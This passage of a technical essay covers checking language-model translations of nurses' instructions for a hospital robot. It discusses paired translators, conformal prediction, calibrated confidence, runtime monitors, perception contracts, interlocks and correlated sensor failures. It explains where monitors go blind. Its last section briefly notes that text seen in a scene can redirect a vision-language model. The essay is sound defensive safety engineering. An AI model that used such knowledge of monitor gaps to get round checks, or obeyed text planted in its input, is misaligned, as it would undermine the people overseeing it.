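The guarantee also depends on brackets. In the mapping as published, "always, p and q" could mean either of these:

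$$\Box p \wedge q \qquad\qquad \Box(p \wedge q)$$

The first requires $q$ only at the start, and the second requires it throughout. The published repair step corrects unbalanced parentheses, so the working system presumably uses parentheses. A hospital that copies the idea should also show the grouping in the nurse's version, for instance by putting each part on its own indented line.

### When two translations agree

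A second translator can work from the original sentence without seeing the first formula. A solver then compares the two results, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, by looking for a sequence of states that satisfies either of these:

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2 \qquad\qquad \varphi_2 \wedge \neg\varphi_1$$

If no situation makes one translator's formula true and the other's false, the two formulas mean the same thing, even if they look different. This agreement is good evidence that the translation is correct only if the two translators rarely make the same mistake.

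Suppose each translator is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of cases. If they make the same mistake in a fifth of those cases, they agree on a wrong translation in 0.05% of all cases. But if the second translator repeats half of the first one's errors, they agree on a wrong translation in $0.05 \times 0.5 = 2.5\%$ of all cases, 50 times as often.

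| Per 10,000 instructions | Independent errors | Half of the errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| same mistake, so nobody notices | 5 | 250 |
| translations disagree | 970 | about 500 |

The second pair causes only about half as many disagreements, so it would seem more reliable in daily use. The hospital can find out which kind of pair it has by running both translators on instructions with known meanings. In 1,000 such instructions, it should expect about 25 shared mistakes from the second pair and probably none or one from the first.

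Engineers of safety-critical systems have faced this problem for decades. Some build several versions of a program with separate teams and compare the outputs, hoping the teams won't make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They ran a million test cases on 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the students had all faced the same difficult cases.

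Running the same language model twice mainly protects against random variation. Similarly, three identical airspeed probes protect an aircraft against one broken probe, but ice can block all three. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is less likely to fail with them. A different language model also helps more than a second run of the same one, though both may have learned from much of the same text. Amazon's policy checker still gave some wrong approvals when three translations agreed.

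How a system combines the results also matters. On Clark and Katz's long sentences, a majority vote of three judges rejected fewer wrong formulas than the best judge alone, because the other two accepted almost everything. For a safety rule, one objection should be enough to stop the errand.

### A second translator that isn't a language model

Clark and Katz get their second translation from a grammar instead. Their system checks formulas in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", in four steps:

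1. A hand-built grammar of English finds the possible structures of the sentence.
2. Another program works out the possible scopes. "A cleaner inspects every ward" could mean that one cleaner inspects them all or that each ward has its own.
3. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
4. A solver compares these formulas with the language model's.

The system certifies the model's formula if it is equivalent to any of the sentence's readings. It rejects the formula only after searching all the structures and scopes and finding no supported reading that is equivalent. Otherwise it abstains, for example when the sentence is too complicated.

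On the long sentences, the check accepted all 1,000 correct formulas and rejected all 1,000 wrong ones. Clark and Katz then used it to screen statements for questions that required several translated statements. Every answer the system gave was correct, but it gave no answer if even one statement was uncertified, so it answered only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

The certificate depends on the grammar producing only readings that the sentence can really have, but the grammar sometimes produced others. For sentences like "Some wards are not clear", the system certified a formula meaning that *no* ward is clear. Clark and Katz explain that this reading follows from the grammar's rules, although English speakers wouldn't normally intend it. The system could also certify a reasonable reading that the speaker didn't intend, such as one in which "a cleaner" could be any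 cleaner when the speaker meant a particular one.

Users also have to trust the fixed rules in the third step. A language model helped write a separate set for each kind of text, and the team tested them on benchmark cases. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to controlled English that already has rules written for it. The system doesn't recognise synonyms, so "mopping" wouldn't match `cleaning`. It also has no temporal operators, so it can't express "always" or "before noon". A hospital could use it today for simple standing facts and policies, but would need a new version for the nurse's errand.

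### Asking a person

Showing people a formula is a poor way to find out what the nurse meant, even though only people can say. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve what they saw, which made them worse at spotting faulty constraints, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

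These constraints were more complicated than a typical hospital errand, and nobody had translated them into English. A plain description should help, but a person can still approve one that contains all the right conditions in the wrong arrangement, like the faulty airline policy in the tests by Palumbo and colleagues.

When two translations disagree, the solver has already found a concrete situation that shows the difference, a sequence of states that satisfies only one of the formulas. For the two meanings of "keep out", it would be a run in which the robot is already in Ward 3 when cleaning starts. Code can turn that run into a question: "If the cleaners arrive while I'm in the ward, may I finish crossing?" The nurse can answer without knowing formal logic, and an engineer can add her answer to the standing examples so that the next nurse isn't asked the same question.

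## Using uncertainty to ask, look again or stop

Every question to the nurse takes her time, so the system should ask only when it has good reason to doubt a translation. Older robots used confidence thresholds to make such decisions. In Calinescu and colleagues' waypoint example, the robot continued only if its network was at least 80% confident of a clear path, which lowered the chance of a collision from 2.8% to 1.2%. The researchers could predict that effect because they had measured the network's errors on thousands of examples. A language model can also report 80% confidence, but that figure may not match how often it is right.

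### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the translations with a score of 80% are correct. A designer can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these scores and poorly on another.

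| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| token probability | how likely the model was to write exactly this text | other texts with the same meaning |
| stated confidence | the number the model writes when asked how sure it is | almost anything, if the model always writes a high number |
| agreement between samples | how often repeated attempts give the same meaning | a mistake that the model makes every time |

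Token probabilities are hard to interpret for a whole formula. If a formula has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, the probability of the full text is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, even if every alternative was a harmless rewording. Some providers also don't reveal these probabilities.

Any model can state its confidence, but the results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%. Several models did worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy. Small models can do even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*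 (2026) cites a finding that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Training can make calibration better or worse. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. A training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) improved it. For answers chosen by majority vote, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from about 18 to 10 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar kinds. The trained model's gap on unfamiliar kinds was therefore still about as large as the untrained model's gap on familiar ones.

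*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that studies disagree about which of the three scores is best, and that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about agreement between translations into temporal logic. GPT-5.2 translated each instruction five times into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits. The result was wrong 78% of the time when the five translations disagreed and 37.5% of the time when they agreed. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to stop, but too many of the agreed translations were wrong for agreement to be a good reason to go ahead.

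A designer can't copy an 80% threshold from an older robot without checking what the score means for this module and these instructions. Conformal prediction is a systematic way to check.

### Conformal prediction with 99 examples

Suppose the hospital wants the correct formula to be among the module's candidates at least 90% of the time.

1. An engineer collects 99 instructions whose correct formulas are known.
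2. The module translates each instruction ten times. The instruction's score is the share of attempts that *didn't* produce the correct formula, so eight correct attempts out of ten give a score of 0.2.
3. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new instruction, the module again makes ten attempts. Code keeps every formula with a score of at most 0.7, which means that it appeared in at least three attempts.
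5. If one formula remains, the planner uses it. If several remain, the system asks the nurse, and if none do, it stops.

Suppose "before noon" is a deadline for the samples in six translations, a limit on the prohibition in three, and a description of the wards in one. Code keeps the first two readings, and the robot asks which one she meant.

The cut-off is the 90th score because the new instruction makes 100. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct formula is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off. For $n$ examples and a target error rate of $\alpha$, the position of the cut-off is

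$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.9\rceil=90$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

This works even if the module's confidence is badly calibrated, which makes the method attractive for language models. A poor score only makes the sets of candidates larger. In the extreme case, the correct formula never appears for ten or more of the 99 instructions. The guarantee still holds, but the set is useless because the cut-off is 1 and every possible formula passes, including those the module never wrote.

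The number of examples limits how low the error target can be. With 99 examples, the lowest possible target is 1%, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. Each example needs a formula that somebody has checked.

### What the 90% doesn't cover

The guarantee depends on new instructions resembling the calibration examples. If the hospital collected its examples from day nurses, the guarantee may not hold at night, when people ask for different things in different words. It may also fail after the hospital opens a new building or changes the model.

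Even when nothing changes, the 90% is an average over all instructions. Suppose a fifth of them contain prohibitions. If the sets include the correct formula for 97.5% of the other instructions but only 60% of those with prohibitions, the average is still 90%. The hospital can calibrate separately on instructions with prohibitions, but it needs enough examples of them.

The guarantee also applies to each translation, not to a working day. If a robot receives twenty instructions and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty sets contain the correct formula is

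$$0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$$

To cover everything on at least 90% of days, the hospital could lower the error target to 0.5% per instruction, since twenty times 0.5% is 10%. This works even if the errors aren't independent, but it requires at least 199 calibration examples and will lead to more questions.

### Building a formula one piece at a time

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a translator that builds each formula piece by piece. At each step, GPT-4o receives the instruction and the partial formula and supplies the next operator or condition. The program queries it ten times, discards invalid answers, and merges synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle". If more than one answer passes the cut-off, DeepSeek V3 goes through the same process, and only answers that pass for both models remain. If several remain, the user chooses one. If the correct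 piece isn't among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

Sundarsingh and colleagues score each calibration example by its worst step. The score is the lowest share of answers that either model gave to the correct piece at any step, so a single cut-off covers the whole formula. A separate guarantee for each piece would be too weak, because a formula with 30 pieces, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, would be entirely right only about 21% of the time.

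They tested this on delivery and transport instructions, with 200 calibration examples.

| Target | Correct, two models | Formulas needing the user | Correct, one model | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

Each result averages ten rounds of 20 test instructions, so differences of a percentage point mean little. Taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step, without any cut-off or help, scored 87.4% on a similar set. The second model mainly reduced the need for user help, which fell from 36.5% of formulas to 4% at the strictest target.

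The guarantee assumes that the user always picks the correct piece. This would be hard for a nurse, who would have to choose between "always" and "eventually" in a half-finished formula. Participants in the study by Siu, Leahy and Mann judged temporal-logic constraints correctly only 45% of the time. A hospital would have to present the choices as concrete situations and then test whether nurses choose correctly.

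"Correct" also means correct according to whoever labelled the calibration examples. An engineer who labels every "before noon" as a deadline calibrates the module to their own reading of the phrase. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that some of their instructions had a second reasonable reading, which they counted as wrong. If a later user prefers that reading, the guarantee may no longer hold.

The most worrying result came when the team kept the old calibration but tested unfamiliar instructions about sending messages, greeting people and exploring. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with a 95% target and to 84.5% with a 99% target, yet the system requested help with only 3.5% and 6% of the formulas, respectively. In most failures, at least one model's set did not contain the correct piece. A designer therefore can't rely on the module to request help more often on unfamiliar tasks.

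### Accepting or withholding a translation

Wang and colleagues decide whether to trust a formula after it has been translated, without changing the translator. Their score combines disagreement among five translations with a back-translation check, and a higher score means more doubt.

They set the cut-off by counting mistakes. For each possible cut-off, they count the wrong formulas in the calibration set that it would accept, and they choose the most permissive one for which

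$$\frac{\text{accepted errors}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 examples and a 10% limit, this allows at most nine accepted errors. On average, at most 10% of all new instructions should then produce a formula that is both wrong and accepted.

That limit is a share of all translations, including the withheld ones, so more than 10% of the *accepted* formulas could be wrong. The last column below shows what that share would be if the system's errors reached the full 10%.

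| Type of formula | Translator's error rate | Accepted | Accepted formulas that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| signal temporal logic | 48% | 35% | 29% |
| spatial and temporal logic | about 15% | 89% | 11% |
| LTL | 50% to 65% | 0% | none accepted |

In the first row, the system withholds about two-thirds of the formulas, and more than a quarter of the rest could still be wrong. A better translator helps much more than a better cut-off. Some of the errors may also come from the benchmark, which pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. The two signals complement each other. On signal temporal logic, the system couldn't meet the 10% limit using disagreement alone, so it withheld everything. It accepted 28% using back-translation alone and 35% using both.

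Over 100 random splits of the data, the method's average results were within its limits or within a statistical margin of them. In another test with fixed cut-offs, accepted errors reached 12.5% and 13.7% of instructions at two of the three difficulty levels, even though the instructions were of a familiar kind. This is probably because the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. A hospital should therefore set the limit below the error rate it can tolerate.

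Wang and colleagues also add a filter that sets aside instructions whose wording is unlike the known examples. In six tests on instructions from a different difficulty level, the filter lowered the rate of accepted errors in five. It made no difference in the sixth, where about 15% of instructions led to an accepted error. Such a filter would have been useful for the unfamiliar tasks in ConformalNL2LTL, but it can miss new instructions that are worded like the known examples.

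### When another picture helps

Another photograph may help if the robot isn't sure whether someone is mopping, but if it isn't sure what the nurse meant by "keep out", it needs to ask her. Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, therefore use separate scores for perception and decisions. Although these are called uncertainty scores, higher values mean more certainty.

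The perception score estimates the chance that the system has identified an object correctly, based on 542 labelled images from a driving simulator. If the score is below a threshold, the vehicle turns its camera, switches to another, or waits and takes a new picture. The decision score estimates the chance that the plan obeys ten traffic rules. To calibrate it, the team ran a model checker on plans for 400 images and compared the results with the model's confidence that its plans followed the rules. During driving, the system computes only the score, which is much faster than running the checker.

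On 50 real driving scenes, taking new pictures raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94. The decision score hardly moved, from 0.28 to 0.31, and only about 32% of the plans followed the rules, so the main weakness was planning rather than perception. Training the model on plans that had passed the checker raised that share to 96%, compared with 93% when the training data included plans based on doubtful images. Four of the 50 plans still broke a rule, but all four had decision scores below the threshold, so withholding plans below it left no violations. At most 46 plans remained, so the true violation rate could still be about 6%, and the paper doesn't report how many good plans the threshold also blocked.

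A stricter threshold means more pictures. These simulator results use the trained model, with the same threshold for both scores.

| Threshold | Objects identified correctly | Extra looks, on average | Plans that follow the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.3 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 1.2 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 3.6 | 98% |

This older remedy carries over well, with some limits. The perception score comes from a classifier that is attached to the image-processing part of the model and has a fixed list of labels. The part that writes text could still misdescribe a scene that the classifier got right. The decision score covers whether the plan follows the rules given the objects the system detected, so it doesn't reveal a pedestrian the camera missed.

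Looking repeatedly also gives the system more chances to make a confident mistake. Suppose each look has a 38% chance of producing a confident correct answer, a 2% chance of a confident wrong one, and a 60% chance of doubt. After one look, the system accepts a wrong answer 2% of the time. If it keeps looking until it is confident, and the looks are independent, that rises to $2/(38+2)$, or 5%. The hospital should measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the repeated looks.

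### Five wordings of the same question

Bhatt and colleagues need access to the model's internals, which a hosted service may not provide. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, use only a model's answers. Before and after each action, their robot asks a vision-language model five versions of the same question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and accepts the majority answer.

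If the five answers are inconsistent, the model suggests a direction, such as left or closer, and the robot moves and tries again. If they are consistent, the model also has to confirm that the view is good enough. In 100 trials of household tasks, such as cutting a lemon, the robot succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% for a system that didn't actively change its viewpoint. The two systems differed in other ways, and the team didn't test the consistency check separately, so the result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

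Taking a majority vote over five wordings of the same question probably helps less than it seems, because all five answers come from the same model and the same image. If a door hides a cleaner, rewording the question won't reveal her. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if 8% of images mislead the model whatever the wording, and only the remaining errors depend on the wording, the vote removes nearly all of those remaining errors and the majority is still wrong about 8% of the time.

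A second source is more useful when it differs more from the first, just as a second translator is more useful when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Another viewpoint can reveal a cleaner who was hidden from the first, but it won't help if the model doesn't recognise a floor-scrubbing machine. The cleaners' own record might help in that case.

When the robot runs out of viewpoints, Oloo and colleagues' procedure returns the latest majority answer, even if the model never confirmed that the view was good enough. That is reasonable for a cup on a table, but a hospital that copies this design should change it so that, for a wet ward, the robot treats the question as unanswered and stays out.

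### Planning with several candidates

Wang and colleagues reject sets of candidate formulas partly because a planner carries out only one. That is a problem for goals, but for constraints the planner can often use the whole set. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two readings of the same prohibition, then

$$\mathit{Plans}(D,I,G,C_1\wedge C_2)=\mathit{Plans}(D,I,G,C_1)\cap\mathit{Plans}(D,I,G,C_2)$$

If the nurse says to keep out "until they're done", she could mean until the cleaners leave or until the floor is dry. The robot can obey both readings by waiting for the floor to dry or taking the corridor, so it doesn't need to ask which she meant. If the set of readings contains her intended rule 90% of the time, a robot that obeys every reading in the set will obey her rule at least 90% of the time.

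Sometimes two readings of an instruction conflict. "Don't get in the cleaners' way" could mean that the robot should leave the ward when the cleaners arrive, or that it should park by the wall and stay still. The planner can't find a plan that satisfies both readings, so the robot has to ask which one was meant.

Candidate facts need more care because listing them all would be dangerous. If only some candidate states include `link(ward3, lab)`, the planner shouldn't rely on that link, but if even one includes `cleaning(ward3)`, the robot should stay out of the ward. The planner therefore has to find a plan that works from every candidate state, which researchers call *conformant planning*. This can be slow when many facts are uncertain, but a hospital could limit it to the few that affect safety.

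Goals are harder to combine. If "the lab" could mean the blood laboratory or the sleep laboratory, the samples can't end up in both. In LTL, the planner may even find a plan that satisfies both

$$\Diamond\,\mathit{at}(\mathit{samples},\mathit{lab})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Diamond\,\mathit{at}(\mathit{samples},\mathit{sleep\_lab})$$

by taking the samples to the blood laboratory, picking them up again and leaving them at the sleep laboratory. Both formulas are true, but the samples may be in the wrong place.

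If the routes to both laboratories start with the corridor, the robot can set off and send the nurse a message on the way. Otherwise the choice depends on how much time a mistake would waste compared with asking. Suppose the blood laboratory is 80% likely, a wrong delivery wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one minute. Guessing wastes $0.2\times30=6$ minutes on average, so the robot should ask. The 80% has to be a measured rate, because an overconfident module would put it at 99%, which would lower the expected waste to 0.3 minutes, and the robot would guess instead of asking.

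### When the answer is both yes and no

A vision-language model may answer "yes" to both "Is anyone cleaning Ward 3?" and "Is Ward 3 free of cleaners?" In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that the robot may enter. A PDDL starting state avoids this because it lists only true facts. But code must then choose one of the answers before planning starts, perhaps whichever arrived last, and the planner gets no record of the conflict.

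In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) describe a program that has a language model try to verify each statement and, separately, try to refute it, then keeps both answers. The main outcomes for "Ward 3 is clear" are:

| Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | evidence only for | enter, if the cleaners have also signed the ward off |
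| no | yes | evidence only against | stay out |
| yes | yes | contradiction | stay out and look again |
| no | no | not enough evidence | stay out and look again |

The closed-world assumption would treat the second and fourth rows alike, although only the fourth calls for another look.

Allen and colleagues reason with these pairs in a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction about one statement doesn't make every other statement true. They found 92 contradictions among 940 stated or inferred claims about medication, and the rest of the knowledge base remained usable. Many of the contradictions came from dangerous inferences, such as that opioids aren't addictive. On two sets of factual questions, asking the model both to verify and to refute each statement raised the F1 score by about 6 percentage points but also led to more withheld answers. The logic is sound relative to the model's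 answers, so it can't correct a false statement that the model verifies and fails to refute.

For a handful of safety facts, the hospital can store evidence for and against in two separate predicates, without a new logic. The cleaners' sign-off sets `confirmed_clear(ward3)`, the camera can set only `cleaning_seen(ward3)`, and the robot may enter only if the first is true and the second is false. The camera can then keep the robot out of a ward that the cleaners signed off by mistake, but no answer from the language model can confirm that a ward is clear.

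## Monitoring the facts during execution and limiting the damage of a wrong one

The cleaners' sign-off for Ward 3 can be correct when the robot leaves the nurses' station and wrong two minutes later if a spill brings the cleaners back. The ward is still listed as clear, so the plan doesn't change. The safety proof shows that the robot never enters a wet ward if certain assumptions hold, and one of them has just failed. Engineers of older verified robots wrote such assumptions down and used a runtime monitor, a program that checks during execution whether they still hold.

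### One description for the proof and the monitor

In the exhaustive check by Dennis and colleagues, the model checker tried every combination of beliefs, including that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Leaving out unlikely combinations makes the check faster, but the proof then doesn't apply if one of them occurs. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, therefore describe the environment by the sequences of events the designers expect, where an event is an action or the addition or removal of a belief. From this description, they generate both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that reports any unexpected event.

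Their cruise-control example assumes that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. To verify one property, the model checker needed 1,677 states and about 8 minutes with these assumptions, and 4,906 states and about 31 minutes without them. The team then changed the program so that the car could no longer override the driver. The property now held only under the assumptions, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can stop the car from ever braking. In a simulator, such a driver could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the violation as soon as the driver accelerated unsafely.

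Such a report means the proof no longer applies. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the system may still be safe, since pressing both pedals doesn't necessarily cause a crash. If the violation occurs during testing, they revise the description and repeat the verification. If it occurs after deployment, they suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system.

The right response to a violation depends on where the robot is. *Agents as Software* (2026) separates violations that the agent should handle by getting fresh information or replanning from those past a point of no return, when it should stop or alert somebody. It also helps to know which assumption failed, and the monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lists the violated ones. If the hospital robot is still outside Ward 3, it can drop the clearance and replan through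 the corridor. If it is already inside, the planner may find no permitted plan because the robot is already breaking the rule. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then, such as leaving slowly by the nearest door.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an older design called Simplex for such cases. A capable but unverified controller runs the system until a monitor detects trouble, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. The switch has to happen early enough for the robot to stop in time. If the monitor checks the clearance every 2 seconds, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop can travel up to 3 metres after the clearance disappears. The robot must therefore slow down or wait for a fresh check at least 3 metres from the door.

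### How wrong a perception output may be

Some perception errors don't matter, and a *perception contract* defines which ones. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe it as a map $M$ that gives a set of acceptable outputs for each true state $x$. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: the perception system's actual output always falls within $M(x)$.
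- *Correctness*: the controller keeps the system safe for every output in $M(x)$.

Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and the contract allows estimates from 18 to 22 metres. If the controller's response is safe for every distance in that range, an error of 2 metres does no harm.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the acceptable network outputs for the TaxiNet aircraft from a model of the aircraft's controller and movement. In a version with three positions and three headings, the network can give nine outputs. When the aircraft is right of the centre line and heading further right, only one output is correct but three are safe, because all three make the controller steer left.

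A robot can't check conformance while it operates, because it would need the true state, which the perception system is there to estimate. Miao and colleagues' program instead estimates the set of states that could have produced the perception system's output, and the controller acts as though the riskiest of them were true. They tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios, most of them in fog and rain. The car finished all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only nine with real lane and vehicle detectors. With the correction, it safely finished 33 of the other 45, and driving time increased by 2.8% on average.

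In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true state had at some point fallen outside the estimated set, so the theorem, though correct, didn't apply. On scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar set to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without it had failed. Their set also contains the true state only with high probability.

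A yes-no fact leaves much less room for error than a distance, because it can't be slightly wrong. For `cleaning(ward3)`, a contract can accept either answer when the ward is dry, since a false alarm only delays the robot. When cleaning is under way, it can accept only "yes". Working backwards from the module's answer to the state of the ward doesn't help either. If the module sometimes misses a cleaner, "no" could mean the ward is dry or wet, and a robot that guards against the riskier possibility, a wet ward, would always stay out.

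The designer can weaken the contract by allowing a delay or a miss rate. For example, the contract could require the module to report cleaning within ten seconds, provided the robot waits at the door for that long. If the contract allows a miss rate, the proof yields only a probability.

For a constraint, the natural contract is that the written formula $\hat\varphi$ must be at least as strict as the intended one:

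$$\hat\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$$

If a nurse says "keep out of wet wards" and the model translates this as "keep out of every ward", the mistranslation is acceptable because a robot that obeys it also obeys the nurse's rule. An impossible formula would also meet this contract, so a solver has to confirm that some behaviour satisfies the translated formula $\hat\varphi$. The contract doesn't suit goals, since delivering the samples to the wrong lab isn't a stricter version of delivering them to the right one. Even for constraints, no sensor can measure $\varphi$, because $\varphi$ is what the nurse meant.

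Păsăreanu and colleagues also built a monitor that uses only the network's outputs. In their model, the starting position and the steering commands determine where the aircraft is, so the monitor can identify a dangerous output without another sensor. However, it interrupts operation frequently, as the chance of violating its assumption approached certainty over long runs for both versions of the network they tested. The method would be useless for wet floors, because the robot's movements don't determine when cleaners arrive. A monitor with only the vision model's answers could guarantee safety only by keeping the robot out of Ward 3 altogether.

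### Why the monitor needs its own evidence

The monitor in Ferrando and colleagues' example receives its events from the same abstraction engine that supplies the agent's beliefs. It detected the unsafe acceleration because the belief "safe" was absent. If a faulty sensor had left that belief in place, the monitor would have accepted the same acceleration.

A monitor for Ward 3 has the same weakness if it takes its facts from the interpretation module. When the module misses a cleaner, the monitor has no record of the cleaning and reports nothing. Verification in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) requires a separate component to judge the work. To check facts about the world, that component also needs its own source of information, which can be hard to find. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), the facts that a monitor needs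 are often unavailable or require special perception modules.

| Source | What it records | How it can miss cleaning | What it shares with the vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| second question to the same model | the same image | same as the first question | almost everything |
| separately trained detector | the same image | the cleaner is out of view | camera, lighting, viewpoint |
| cleaning database | what staff entered | late or missing entries | little, unless the model reads notices printed from it |
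| door sensor | whether the door is shut | somebody has propped the door open | perhaps the network and power supply |
| hard interlock | whether a cleaner has turned a key | the cleaner works without the key | very little |

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a way to train a separate detector. Designers write the safety rules, and a model learns to judge the predicates in those rules from images. Labelers need only mark whether an image satisfies a whole rule, so the hospital could label pictures "may enter" or "may not enter" without marking every mop. But if both detectors use the same camera, neither can see behind a closed door.

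A hard interlock prevents an action whatever the software decides, as when a microwave oven stops because somebody opens the door. In the hospital, the floor-scrubbing machine could require a key, and removing that key from its switch could lower a barrier that stops robots at the ward door. The barrier would work even if every fact in the planner were wrong. However, it would also block an emergency delivery, so somebody nearby must be able to raise it. An interlock that cut the robot's power instead could leave it blocking the doorway when staff need to move a bed.

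### Two sensors for Ward 3

Suppose the cleaners always shut the door while they work, and the robot stays out if either the door sensor or the vision model indicates cleaning. The sensor misses 1 closure in 100, and the vision model misses 1 cleaning in 20. If their failures are independent, both miss the same cleaning with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or once in 2,000 cleanings.

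Now suppose both send their readings over the hospital network, and the software keeps the last reading it received. When the network goes down just before a cleaning, both readings still indicate an open, dry ward. Write $s$ for the share of cleanings that such a failure affects, and assume that all other misses are independent. With miss rates $a$ and $b$, the chance that both miss is

$$s+\frac{(a-s)(b-s)}{1-s}$$

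| Evidence | Missed per 10,000 cleanings |
|---|---|
| vision model alone | 500 |
| vision model, and a monitor that uses its answers | 500 |
| door sensor alone | 100 |
| both, independent | 5 |
| both, with the network causing half of the sensor's misses | 52 |
| both, with the network causing all of the sensor's misses | 100 |

If the network causes all of the sensor's misses, adding the vision model prevents none of them. The hospital can easily fix this particular problem by time-stamping each reading and treating any reading older than a few seconds as missing. The robot then stays out when the network fails, so the shared failure causes a detour instead of sending the robot onto a wet floor.

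The assumption that cleaners close the door may matter more than the sensor's accuracy. If they leave it open 5% of the time, the sensor misses about 6% of cleanings. If their failures are independent, the sensor and camera together would then miss about 30 cleanings per 10,000, six times as many as before. The real number could be lower, because an open door gives the camera a better view. A closed door hides the cleaner from the camera but triggers the sensor, so the two complement each other better than two cameras would.

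The extra safety takes time. Suppose cleaning is under way on one errand in ten, and staff shut the door for other reasons on 20% of the other errands. The sensor then causes 180 needless detours per 1,000 errands, which add up to 9 hours at 3 minutes each.

### What these monitors can't detect

All these sources give evidence about the ward, so they can expose a false fact but not an instruction that the module mistranslated at the start. If the module wrote a rule that forbids only *stopping* in Ward 3, the robot would still cross the wet floor even if every sensor were right, and a monitor generated from that rule would accept the crossing. Afoud and Wu note the same limit for simple programmed checks, which miss any error they weren't written to detect.

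A standing rule gives some protection. The hospital can write a monitor for "never enter a wet ward" once, by hand, and run it on every errand, whatever the language model produces. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime verification in practice.

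Sometimes the intention is also recorded elsewhere. A doctor's order for a blood test normally names the laboratory, so code can scan the label on the samples and compare the laboratory in the order with the one in the goal. Before the robot sets off, this check would catch a goal that wrongly sends the samples to the sleep laboratory. A spoken request like "keep out of Ward 3, the patients are asleep" has no such record, so the only safeguards are the checks on the translation itself.

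### Text that the model may take as an instruction

A vision-language model may treat text in a scene or document as part of its instructions, because that text reaches it through the same input as the designer's question. The text could be an attack, but a notice addressed to porters might have the same effect by accident. A classifier with a fixed list of labels may mistake a poster for a pedestrian, but the words on the poster can't give it a new task.

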